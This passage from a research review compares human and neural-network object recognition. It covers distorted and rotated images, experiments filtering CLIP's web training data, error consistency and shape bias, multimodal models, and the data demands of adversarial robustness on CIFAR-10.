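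Imagen's average accuracy was 70.6%, almost the same as CLIP's. It matched people on blurred images, where the 2021 networks had failed, but did much worse than people on rotated images and on high-pass images, which keep only fine detail. Its shape bias was 99%, slightly above the human average. Jaini and colleagues suggest that learning to remove noise leads a network to rely on the coarse structure of an image, which would help with blur and hurt with high-pass filtering. Across 60 networks, accuracy on blurred images was correlated with shape bias (r = 0.59), which fits this explanation but doesn't establish the cause.

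Large training sets also make it less clear what the benchmark measures, because distortions that are new to an ImageNet network may be familiar to one trained on images from the web. Geirhos and colleagues thought CLIP had probably seen more greyscale and low-contrast pictures, but was unlikely to have seen eidolons or cue-conflict images.

### Unusual poses and longer viewing

People in the 2021 benchmark always had 200 milliseconds per image, while the experiment on unusual poses varied the viewing time. The researchers rendered 3D models of 51 everyday objects, such as a violin and a corkscrew, without a background. For each object they used one upright view and up to two views from unusual angles. Observers chose between two names, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

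Two groups of 12 people saw the images for either 40 or 150 milliseconds before a mask. Everyone then judged the images again with no time limit. The researchers also tested five vision networks and seven vision-language models.

| Observer | Upright objects | Unusual poses |
|---|---|---|
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
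| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

The vision networks were about as accurate as people who had only 40 milliseconds. Training on much more data did not solve the problem. The best network, SWAG, had trained on 3.6 billion images and scored 70.1%. However, earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that larger training sets generally help with rotated objects.

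The researchers selected the poses with Noisy Student, the most accurate network of the 2021 benchmark. For each object they picked one angle at which the network recognised it and, where they could find one, an angle at which the network failed. Other networks tend to fail on the same views, so this selection lowered their scores somewhat. But even on the views that Noisy Student recognised, the five networks averaged only 80%, while people with no time limit were right almost every time.

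Vision-language models from 2024 varied widely. Gemini 1.5 Flash nearly matched people with unlimited time, GPT-4o scored 84.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 62.5%. The researchers could not explain Gemini's success. Its training data might have included more rotated objects, or the same objects used in the test, since the 3D models were available online.

The benefit of unlimited viewing does not come from time alone, because that condition also had no mask, let people read the two names while looking, and used images they had already seen once. The improvement from 40 to 150 milliseconds avoids these problems because separate groups of people did the same task. It also narrows down the possible causes, since eye movements and exchanges between the visual system and other brain regions mostly start after 150 milliseconds. The researchers think earlier processes are more likely, either the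 brain gathering more information from the image over time or signals passing back and forth within the visual system.

Even at 40 milliseconds, people and the networks failed on different images. The networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its legs look like matches, while most people recognised it. People had trouble with a jellyfish that resembled a lampshade, but the networks could use the fine pattern on its surface and named it correctly.

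The researchers conclude that the gap between people and networks remains. Their result is consistent with the 2021 scores, because turning an object in depth hides some of its parts and reveals others, while blur and noise leave the view unchanged. It shows that robustness to one kind of change need not extend to another. Networks trained on rotated pictures handle objects turned within the picture but still struggle with objects turned in depth.

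### The 2023 assessment

Wichmann and Geirhos reviewed this evidence in 2023 and judged networks to be "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They accepted that networks trained on at least 14 million images had reached nearly human robustness to distortion. Their doubts concerned blur, unusual viewpoints, reliance on texture, vulnerability to adversarial perturbations, and errors that differ from people's. They estimated that the best networks' error consistency with people was about half that between two people. Going by the table above, CLIP's is closer to two thirds.

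Wichmann and Geirhos's main argument is a thought experiment. Someone could assemble a test from adversarial images and slightly unusual viewpoints on which people did well and networks got almost everything wrong, or select distorted images that networks recognise and people do not. They argue that neither test would be possible if people and networks recognised objects in similar ways. This is a strong argument against the claim that the two work alike, but it is not evidence against the networks' scores on the 17 datasets.

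Wichmann and Geirhos also doubted that more data of the same kind would remove the remaining differences. Photographs from the web share biases, such as a sharp subject against a blurred background, and a larger collection usually has them too. They were equally sceptical that networks lack some ability that only recurrent processing can provide. Any recurrent network that runs for a limited time can be rewritten as a deeper network without feedback connections that computes the same answers. On this view, people might improve with longer viewing because they do more computation, which a network could in principle do without feedback. They described their verdict as a snapshot and expected networks to improve on all of these weaknesses.

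## Whether large training sets already contain the test conditions

CLIP came close to human accuracy in the 2021 benchmark, but its training images came from the web, which is full of sketches, paintings and blurred photographs. It may therefore have scored well only because it had trained on images similar to those in the test.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of 400 million captioned web images, for the kinds of noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage in ImageNet-C, a standard benchmark of image corruptions. They easily found similar images.

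Finding these images in a training set does not prove that they make a network robust. To test that, researchers have to change the training images, train a new network and see whether its accuracy drops. OpenAI keeps CLIP's training images private, so other researchers train their own versions of CLIP on public collections.

### Images or captions

CLIP differed from earlier networks in more than its training images. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible reasons for its robustness: the number of training images, the kind of images, the captions, the phrases that name the test categories, and the training objective of matching images with captions.

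Networks that do better on ordinary photographs usually do better on unusual images too. To separate robustness from this general accuracy, Fang and colleagues used a measure called effective robustness:

effective robustness = accuracy on unusual images − accuracy predicted from the score on ordinary photographs

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the scores of many ImageNet networks. A network on the curve has an effective robustness of zero, however accurate it is.

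To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one network to match the photographs with this text, as CLIP does, and another to predict the usual class labels. The two had similar effective robustness, and neither came close to OpenAI's CLIP.

In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used about 15 million Flickr images. They took a network that had learned from these images without their captions and trained it to classify the 1.7 million whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the unusual images. A network trained like CLIP on all the images and captions scored only slightly higher, at 37.9% and 19.9%.

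Changing the test phrases or the training objective did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Earlier research had found that training on a random sample of a dataset lowers accuracy but not effective robustness, so Fang and colleagues also ruled out the number of images, which left the kind of images as the remaining explanation. Their experiments do not show which images matter. They also do not cover artificial noise or blur, because the tests used only new photographs, sketches and artworks.

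### Removing near-copies of the test images

CLIP's training set may contain images almost identical to the test images. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) examined this with six test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white sketches of ImageNet's classes. They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised up to 69% of the sketches that had near-duplicates in LAION, but 35% of those with no similar image there.

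Their filter uses an existing CLIP network, which turns each image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content and style get similar lists. For each test sketch, the researchers found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. After this, LAION was no closer to any sketch than ImageNet was. The filter removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images.

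A new CLIP trained on the remaining images recognised 44.8% of the sketches, compared with 50.2% for one trained on the unfiltered set. An ImageNet network with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would recognise only about 14%, so CLIP kept an effective robustness of about 31 percentage points. Deleting near-copies of all six test sets lowered CLIP's accuracy on sketches slightly further, to 44.1%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that near-copies could not explain most of CLIP's robustness, but noted that the training set still contained many other sketches.

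### Removing whole styles

In a follow-up, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) removed entire styles of image from the training data. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand as natural images, renditions (such as sketches, paintings and clip art) or ambiguous. They judged mainly by texture, counting images with fine, realistic surface detail as natural and those with flat or simplified surfaces as renditions.

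The researchers then trained classifiers on these labels and used them to sort a LAION subset of 200 million images. They set the classifiers strictly enough that, in a check against hand labels, 98% of the selected images were correct. This produced a set of 57 million natural images and another of 16 million renditions.

They trained CLIP on the natural images alone and compared it with versions trained on other sets of the same size:

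| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on natural images | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

When CLIP was trained without renditions, its accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, but its accuracy on natural images did not fall. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also ran their classifiers on the training set from the near-copy experiment and found that the earlier filter had left at least 11 million renditions in it.

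### Why the two filters give different answers

The near-copy filter removes images that resemble a test image in both content and style. If the test image is a sketch of a dog, the filter removes very similar sketches of dogs but leaves sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP could learn from the remaining sketches how sketches relate to photographs, and apply that to dogs, which it has learned to recognize from photographs. Removing all sketches from the training set takes away this opportunity.

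Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this explanation directly. They trained CLIP models on sets of about the same size but with different mixtures of images, then tested every model on sketches of the same objects.

| Training images | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
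| Photographs and four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same, plus sketches of other objects | 36.9% |
| Photographs and all styles, including sketches of the tested objects | 44.3% |

The near-copy filter leaves a training set like the one in the third row, and the style filter leaves one like the first. By these figures, CLIP can get about 70% of the possible improvement without training on a sketch of any tested object. It gets over 40% without training on any sketches, although sketches were not entirely new to it because the four other styles included simple line drawings.

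When the added sketches showed objects that were also possible answers in the test, accuracy was 28.1%, lower than with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the network learned to classify any sketch as one of the objects sketched in its training data.

Variety did not help with every style either. On very simple doodles, a network trained on all the styles scored 50.7% for objects it had seen as doodles in training, but 1.7% for other objects. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed doodles more separately from other images, which may be why training on other styles did not carry over. They also found that CLIP did better than ordinary classifiers trained on the same mixtures of images, so captions may matter more than Fang and colleagues concluded.

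A network's success on new images depends on more than whether it trained on similar-looking ones. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) reports that CLIP handles new combinations of objects better when it has seen each object more often in training. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), the best predictor of success on a new style was how well the network already matched the images with their class names, which was a better predictor than the images' similarity to the training set.

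### Distortions designed to be new

The filtering experiments do not settle the question for noise and blur. In the style experiment, blurry and grainy photographs counted as natural if their texture was still visible, so many probably stayed in the training set.

Exposure may not explain everything. Blurred photographs are common on the web, but none of the 52 networks in the 2021 benchmark came close to people on blurred images. Grainy web photographs may not prepare a network for computer-generated noise either, since Geirhos and colleagues found in 2018 that training on one kind of noise barely helped with another.

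Li and colleagues changed the test instead of filtering the training data. They designed six distortions that are unlikely to appear even in web collections, and tested 58 networks and 19 people on 16 object categories. People saw each image for 2.5 seconds, more than ten times as long as in the Tübingen test. The table gives the accuracy of people and of the best network overall, a member of the EVA family, averaged over five strengths of each distortion.

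| Distortion | People | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: small pictures of similar colour replace parts of the image | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines: short coloured strokes replace the image | 43.6% | 53.6% |
| Glitch: parts of the image and its colours shift sideways | 71.0% | 70.8% |
| Checkerboard: squares become much lighter or darker | 53.1% | 97.2% |
| Geometric shapes cover the image | 34.3% | 81.0% |
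| Stickers: patches from other photographs cover the image | 29.1% | 53.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 67.5% |

Even the best person on each distortion scored only 55.2% on average. GPT-4o scored 54.1%, and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

The distortions seem to have been largely new to the networks, since training another web-trained network on them raised its average accuracy from about 57% to 88% in Li and colleagues' tests. But even a distortion that is rare on the web can resemble something in a network's training. Some networks learn by filling in hidden patches of images, which Li and colleagues suggest could help when stickers or shapes cover an object. The evidence for this is mixed. BEiT v2, which learned this way, scored 43.8% with stickers but only 11.8% with geometric shapes.

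The networks may also rely on the background. At the highest strength, stickers hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues think some networks identify it from the bits of background still visible. Almost all of the best network's lead over people comes from the checkerboard, shapes and stickers distortions. On the other three, it averaged 58% and people averaged 55%.

### What counts as new for a person

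People have also seen fog, blur and drawings, and nobody can remove that experience and retest them. If familiarity makes a network's score on sketches less impressive, it should make a person's score less impressive too.

Geirhos and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2017 and replied that human vision must generalise to new distortions, because people also did much better than networks on eidolons, scrambled images that hardly anyone has seen in daily life. But eidolons imitate what people see in the corner of the eye, so people may have a lifetime of experience with something similar. The experiment did not test whether that experience helps them recognise an eidolon in the centre of their view.

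Eidolons are probably very rare on the web, yet the best networks in the 2021 benchmark recognised them more accurately than people did. If people's success with eidolons is evidence of generalisation, then so is the networks' success.

Huber and colleagues found that young children, who have had less time to encounter distortions, were already about as robust as adults. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) instead sets aside the question of past exposure and ranks distortions by how much they lower human accuracy.

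The claim that networks match human generalisation is therefore better supported for artificial distortions than for drawings. The best networks do about as well as people, or better, on eidolons, mosaics and glitched images, which are probably rare both in training sets and in people's experience. CLIP's accuracy on sketches depends heavily on the drawings in its training set. This does not show that people generalise better, because the filtering experiments had no human participants and adults have seen many drawings. A direct test for noise and blur would be to remove noisy and blurred photographs from a web collection, retrain a network on the rest, and compare it with people again.

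## Whether networks and people fail on the same images

Two observers can be equally accurate without recognising objects in the same way. Suppose one identifies animals by their outlines and the other by their fur, and each names 80% of a set of photographs correctly. The first will tend to fail when an animal is curled up, and the second when the picture is blurred. Both methods give the right name on easy images, so correct answers reveal little about which method an observer uses. Errors reveal more about the method, and they are more common when images are distorted.

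In the 2021 benchmark, CLIP's errors were the most like people's, but CLIP still agreed with people less than people agreed with each other. Later studies tested whether this gap depends on how hard the images are and whether newer networks have closed it.

### Distortions matched for difficulty

Noise and blur have no common scale, so their levels are hard to compare. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues put distortions on one scale by measuring how much each lowers human accuracy. They reanalysed human answers from 14 of the benchmark's 17 datasets and compared them with the answers of 31 networks.

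Their difficulty score is Glass's delta, a standard measure of how far one group's average lies from that of a reference group:

delta = (mean logit on distorted images − mean logit on undistorted images) / standard deviation of the logits on undistorted images

The logit of an accuracy *a* is ln(*a* / (1 − *a*)), which spreads out accuracies that bunch up near 100%. On undistorted images, people's logits had a mean of 2.14 (about 89% accuracy) and a standard deviation of 0.28. If a distortion lowers accuracy to 75%, the logit is 1.10 and delta is (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28 = −3.7. At 50% accuracy, delta is −7.6.

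The researchers fitted a mixture of bell curves to these scores, which sorted the distortion levels into four groups:

- **Reference:** undistorted images and distortions that hardly affect people.
- **Near:** distortions that lower human accuracy moderately.
- **Far:** distortions that lower it a lot, but leave some objects recognisable.
- **Extreme:** distortions so strong that people can only guess. The researchers left these out of the comparison with networks.

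They then measured agreement in two ways. Error consistency (kappa) measures whether two observers are right and wrong on the same images. Misclassification agreement measures how often two observers give the same wrong answer on images they both get wrong. They averaged the two measures and divided each network's agreement with people by people's agreement with each other.

On near distortions, vision-language models and convolutional networks agreed with people more than vision transformers did. On far distortions, vision-language models and vision transformers agreed with people more than convolutional networks did. These differences were statistically significant (p < 0.01). The paper's introduction swaps convolutional networks and transformers, but its results, abstract and discussion all support the order given here.

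Part of this ranking may come from accuracy. Kappa cannot be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy, and matching images for human difficulty does not make the networks equally accurate. Transformers were often more accurate than the other networks on mild distortions, which could lower their kappa there. Convolutional networks did badly on strong blur, where their kappa fell almost to zero. The convolutional networks and most of the transformers had trained on ImageNet. The vision-language models had trained on far more images, and also on text, so their steady agreement with people can't be credited to language alone.

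Overall, no network agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other. The gap was smaller for misclassification agreement, and several networks came close to the human level on near distortions. Some images apparently lead people and networks to choose the same wrong object.

People also agreed with each other less as the images got harder. On near distortions they tended to fail on the same images and often gave the same wrong name. On far distortions, their agreement on wrong names fell faster than their agreement on which images were hard. The gap was extreme at very low contrast, where people agreed closely on which images they could recognise but hardly at all on what to call the others.

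### Which wrong answers people and networks give

Error consistency does not measure which wrong answer each observer gives. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, examined which categories observers confuse and whether the confusion runs mainly in one direction, as when an observer often calls cats dogs but rarely calls dogs cats.

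The invented example below shows two observers who each saw 100 images per category. Both were right 80% of the time overall.

| Image shown | Observer A answered dog / cat / bear | Observer B answered dog / cat / bear |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 80 / 12 / 8 | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| Cat | 9 / 80 / 11 | 30 / 70 / 0 |
| Bear | 11 / 9 / 80 | 30 / 0 / 70 |

The asymmetry of a pair of classes is the difference between its two error rates. Observer A labelled 12% of dogs as cats and 9% of cats as dogs, an asymmetry of 0.03. Breadth is the share of pairs with any asymmetry, and strength is the average asymmetry of those pairs. Observer A has a breadth of 1, because all three pairs are slightly asymmetric, and a strength of about 0.03. Observer B has a breadth of 0.67 and a strength of 0.30, because all of its wrong answers are "dog".

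Caglar and colleagues applied these measures to the answers from the 2018 experiments, in which 16 categories make 120 possible pairs. People resembled observer A and the networks resembled observer B:

| Observer | Breadth | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.712 | 0.042 |
| All networks | 0.535 | 0.141 |
| Networks trained on one distortion | 0.503 | 0.030 |
| Networks trained on several kinds of noise | 0.583 | 0.025 |

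The three standard networks, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, did not differ significantly from people in average accuracy, but their errors were concentrated in fewer categories. Across all networks, the three most common wrong categories accounted for 63% of errors, compared with 41% for people. The most common wrong answers also changed with the distortion. For ResNet-152, they were "dog" on one type of eidolon, "bottle", "chair" and "clock" on high-pass images, and "dog" and "keyboard" on images with uniform noise.

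Training networks on distorted images made their asymmetries as weak as people's, or weaker, but not as broad. These networks were also much more accurate than people, at nearly 80% compared with 56%. One would expect fewer errors to produce fewer asymmetric pairs, so the networks' accuracy may partly explain why their asymmetries were less broad.

Caglar and colleagues then tested newer networks, including a group they describe as the most human-like in error consistency. This group, which included CLIP, BiT-M and Noisy Student, had an average breadth of 0.495, compared with 0.923 for people. The description does not fit Noisy Student, which had a lower kappa with people than a standard ResNet-50 in the 2021 benchmark.

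The size of this difference is doubtful too. Breadth counts any asymmetry, however small, so it rises with the number of answers. The human data had about 308 answers per category, and each network's data had about 77. When the researchers cut the 2018 human data to one person's share of the answers, its breadth fell to about 0.33. The evidence on strength is better. For individual people, they report strengths of 0.024 to 0.043, well below the 0.121 to 0.154 of the standard networks and one large group of networks trained on distorted images.

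They also propose that broad, weak confusions let an observer keep more information about the categories as images get worse. Simulations with accuracy held constant supported this idea, but in the data from people and networks, most of the relationship disappeared once they took accuracy into account.

### Networks that favour shape

Cue-conflict images, in which shape and texture indicate different objects, provide the strongest evidence that large networks have become more like people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* reports a shape bias of 87% for one version of ViT-22B, when most networks scored between 20% and 30%. Jaini and colleagues then found shape biases between 92% and 99% in three networks that generate pictures: Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti. Individual people's scores covered the same range.

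The table compares shape bias on cue-conflict images with accuracy and kappa over all 17 datasets. The human accuracy and kappa values are from Wolff and colleagues.

| Observer | Shape bias | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | about 72% | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99% | 71% | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 69% | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 58% | 0.23 |
| ViT-22B (one of three versions) | 87% | 80% | 0.26 |
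| CLIP, one phrase per category | 80% | 55% | 0.26 |
| CLIP, 80 phrases per category | 57% | 71% | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, trained and tested with added noise | 78% | 43% | 0.18 |
| Standard ResNet-50 | 21% | 56% | 0.21 |

Imagen matched people in shape bias and accuracy, and had the highest kappa of any network tested on the benchmark at that time. On cue-conflict images, the three generative networks made errors more like people's than like other networks'. These results are evidence against the view that networks inevitably rely on texture. But across all 17 datasets, Imagen's kappa with people was still well below the kappa between two people.

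A high shape bias does not guarantee human-like errors. Training and testing a ResNet-50 with added noise raised its shape bias from 21% to 78% but lowered its accuracy and kappa. Using 80 phrases instead of one with CLIP lowered its shape bias by 23 percentage points but slightly raised its kappa. An earlier comparison of four networks by Geirhos and colleagues found a clearer link on cue-conflict images alone, where kappa rose from 0.066 to 0.195 as shape bias rose from 20.5% to 81.4%. Relying on shape seems to make a network's errors more like people's when shape and texture conflict, but to matter less on other images.

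ViT-22B's record results also came from different versions of the network. Of the three versions, the most accurate had a kappa of only 0.197, and the least accurate had the highest kappa, 0.281.

### How certain the rankings are

Many of these differences in kappa are small. When Klein and colleagues recalculated the 2021 results, every network's 95% confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. They found the same problem in Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks by how closely they resemble the brain and human behaviour. CLIP came first there on error consistency, but any of the top ten could have been second.

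This reanalysis did not include Imagen. Imagen's lead over CLIP is only about 0.03, and Jaini and colleagues gave no confidence interval for it, so the lead may not be reliable. The gap between networks and people is larger and more reliable, but part of it may arise because two people usually differ less in accuracy than a network and a person do.

Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. They add that people should ideally be right on exactly half of the images. Kappa can then be read as the share of outcomes copied from people, even when the network's accuracy differs from theirs.

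### Doubts about the cue-conflict images

Shape bias has a different problem, because people often can't tell what the textures in the cue-conflict images are. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to name the shape in some images and the texture in others. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for shapes and 0.29 for textures.

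This suggests that people in the original experiment may have favoured shape, even when the researchers told them to name the texture, partly because they could not recognise the texture. A shape bias of 96% or 99% therefore does not show that an observer would ignore a clear texture.

Networks also had trouble with these images. When Kim and colleagues allowed convolutional networks to answer with any ImageNet class, 4% of the answers matched the shape, 21% matched the texture and about three quarters matched neither. The researchers made a new set of separate shape and texture images, on which agreement between people was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture. The same kind of network recognised 46% of the new shapes and 63% of the new textures.

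*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) adds to the earlier evidence that the background matters. It found that removing background texture raised networks' shape bias. For ordinary networks, the increase was as large as the one from training on restyled images. Results also depend on the objects chosen. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) found that the balance between shape and texture answers varied greatly between categories.

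### Multimodal chat models

Recent multimodal models can answer questions about a picture, but the early ones did not share people's strong preference for shape. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), GPT-4V had one of the lowest shape biases of the models tested, and models with larger language components did not consistently score higher.

*DistortBench* (2026) tested whether such models can identify the distortion in an image, rather than the object. The best of 18 models was right 61.9% of the time and GPT-5.4 51.6%. Individual people averaged 60.2%, and their majority vote was right 65.7% of the time. The best model was about as good as a typical person at identifying distortions, but this test does not show whether it recognises the same distorted objects as people do.

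Athreya and Malladi (2026) provide the most direct comparison of errors in *More Accurate, Less Human*. They tested 45 models on 80 black silhouettes from the earlier Tübingen experiments, for which they had ten people's answers. The models included image networks such as CLIP, seven open-weight multimodal models, and 23 commercial multimodal models.

Thirty-four of the 45 models were more accurate than people. Four of these, all commercial, also had a kappa with people at least as high as the average between two people, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest. The other 30 had a lower kappa, with a median of 78% of the human level. Some of them were as accurate as those four, so high accuracy alone did not produce human-like errors. CLIP had roughly human accuracy and came close to the human level of kappa, while SigLIP, also trained on images and text, was more accurate than people but shared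 few of their errors.

This is the best evidence so far that a model can match people in both accuracy and error consistency. It is compatible with Xu and colleagues' finding that no network reached the human level, because they tested older networks and averaged over many distortions. Silhouettes are also a favourable case, because in the 2021 benchmark they were among the images on which more accurate networks already made more human-like errors. This was not true of noisy or rotated images.

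With only 80 images, the estimates are uncertain, and Athreya and Malladi describe the result as parity with people rather than superiority. The human level is also easier to reach than it may seem, because people's occasional slips lower their agreement with each other. A model without such slips could match that level while still differing systematically from people. The silhouettes and the human answers had also been public for years, so some models' training data may have included them.

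The same models did not generally behave like people. Athreya and Malladi also tested them on three other tasks, such as picking the odd one out among coloured marks or photographs of objects. The models' ranks on different tasks were only weakly to moderately correlated (0.15 to 0.62). Comparing these models with people on noisy, blurred and rotated images, with enough trials to give narrow confidence intervals, would show whether their agreement extends beyond silhouettes.

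## Small crafted perturbations and the data they demand

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an image computed specifically to mislead a network. The network may then label a bear as a truck, while people still see the bear, perhaps with a faint grain over it. By contrast, researchers usually add noise or blur without regard to the network they are testing.

A network that withstands random noise can still fail on an adversarial perturbation, which is chosen to be the worst case rather than a typical one. A very simple classifier might add or subtract each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image and answer according to the total. If every number changes by 8 at random, up or down, most of the changes cancel out and the total typically shifts by about 440. If the changes are chosen so that they all push the total in the same direction, it shifts by almost 25,000. Deep networks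 are more complicated, but a similar effect is one of several proposed explanations for their weakness to adversarial perturbations.

Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Usually, no colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still labels correctly after a standard set of attack programs, called AutoAttack, has searched for a misleading change within that limit. It is an upper limit on true robustness, because a better attack might succeed where these fail. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026), a standard network scores 94.78% on unaltered images and 0% under attack.

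The main defence is adversarial training, which means training on perturbed images. It helps against attacks but did little for ordinary distortions in the 2021 benchmark.

### Why robustness can take more data

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) asked whether a training set large enough for ordinary accuracy is also large enough for adversarial robustness. They studied an artificial problem simple enough for exact proofs.

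Each "image" in this problem is a list of *d* numbers and belongs to one of two equally common classes, whose average images are θ and −θ. An image is its class average plus random noise, drawn separately for each number from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The length of θ is √*d*, so its numbers have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ may grow with *d* but must stay below a constant times *d*^(1/4).

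Under these conditions, a single labelled example is enough to classify new examples with at most 1% error, with high probability. Now suppose an adversary may change every number by up to ε. Schmidt and colleagues proved two further results:

- If ε is between ¼*d*^(−1/4) and ¼, and σ is at most *d*^(1/4)/32, then 64ε²√*d* examples are enough for at most 1% error under attack, again with high probability.
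- If θ is random and σ is a fixed multiple of *d*^(1/4), no learning method does much better than guessing under attack when it has fewer than a constant times ε²√*d*/log *d* examples.

To see where the difference comes from, let *d* be 10,000, let each number in θ be 1 or −1, and let σ be 6.5. A learner with one example can use it as a template. It multiplies each number in a new image by the matching number in the template, adds the products, and answers "same class" if the total is positive. Each number is a very weak clue, but for an image of the same class, the shared signal across all 10,000 numbers adds 10,000 to the total on average. The noise gives the total a standard deviation of about 4,300, so the answer is right about 99% of the time.

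The template is mostly noise, though, and its numbers have an average size of about 5.2. An adversary who shifts every number in the new image by 0.25 against the template lowers the total by about 13,000, which more than cancels the signal. Averaging several examples makes the template less noisy, and with six examples the same attack lowers the total by only about 5,700. That leaves a signal of 4,300, compared with a standard deviation of about 1,800, so accuracy under attack returns to about 99%.

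The proven guarantee is much more conservative. For 10,000 dimensions and ε = 0.25, it gives 64 × 0.0625 × 100 = 400 examples, and it covers only data with far less noise (σ up to about 0.31). That many examples are sufficient, but fewer also work. The lower bound is loose too, since it is less than one example for 10,000 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows how the number of examples needed grows, rather than its exact value. If the noise grows with the dimension as the conditions allow, a hundred times as many dimensions require roughly ten times as many examples for robustness, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy.

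The lower bound holds for every learning method, however much computing power it uses. After only a few examples, even the best estimate of θ is uncertain, so each number in it is close to zero. The adversary can subtract the whole estimate from an image without exceeding the perturbation limit, which removes everything the examples revealed about the class.

### What the theorem leaves out

Schmidt and colleagues model the two classes as clouds of random points. They note that real images may be less noisy than this model assumes, and that the lower bound applies only to learners that must cope with most possible values of θ. A learner that starts with the right prior information about the classes could need fewer examples. People may have a helpful inductive bias of this kind, so the theorem can't show that they need a lot of data to become robust.

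The amount of data needed also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every number is either 1 or −1, so rounding each one to the nearer value undoes the attack, and one example is again enough. A similar step greatly reduced the number of training images a network needed on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost purely black and white, but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10.

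Experiments on photographs are broadly consistent with the theorem. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained network correctly labelled nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it labelled about 87% of the test images correctly. On a collection of more than 600,000 images of house numbers, ordinary accuracy levelled off with far fewer training images than accuracy under attack did.

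Much of the extra data may not need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, point out that one can check whether a network's answer stays the same after a small change without knowing the right answer. However, Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved for similar artificial problems that more data can widen the gap in ordinary accuracy between adversarially trained and standard models before starting to narrow it.

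### A scaling law and its ceiling

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much data and computing power robustness takes in practice. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make more. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results:

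loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

Loss is the error measure that training reduces, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training images. The other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Better synthetic images lower both B and E. With good images, the formula implies that the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate.

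Following this advice, Bartoldson and colleagues raised the record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about 71% to 73.71%. Their network trained on 500 million samples, including 300 million different synthetic images, 6,000 times as many as the original training set. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

The formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. This extrapolates to almost a billion times the computation used in the record run, so the exact ceiling is uncertain. The prediction also assumes current training methods, which better algorithms could replace.

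### How people did on the same images

To find out whether the ceiling came from the networks or the images, three members of the research team classified the 2,629 attacked test images that the record network got wrong. Their average accuracy was about 64%, roughly 25 percentage points lower than on the same images without the perturbations. Assuming they would have recognised all 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

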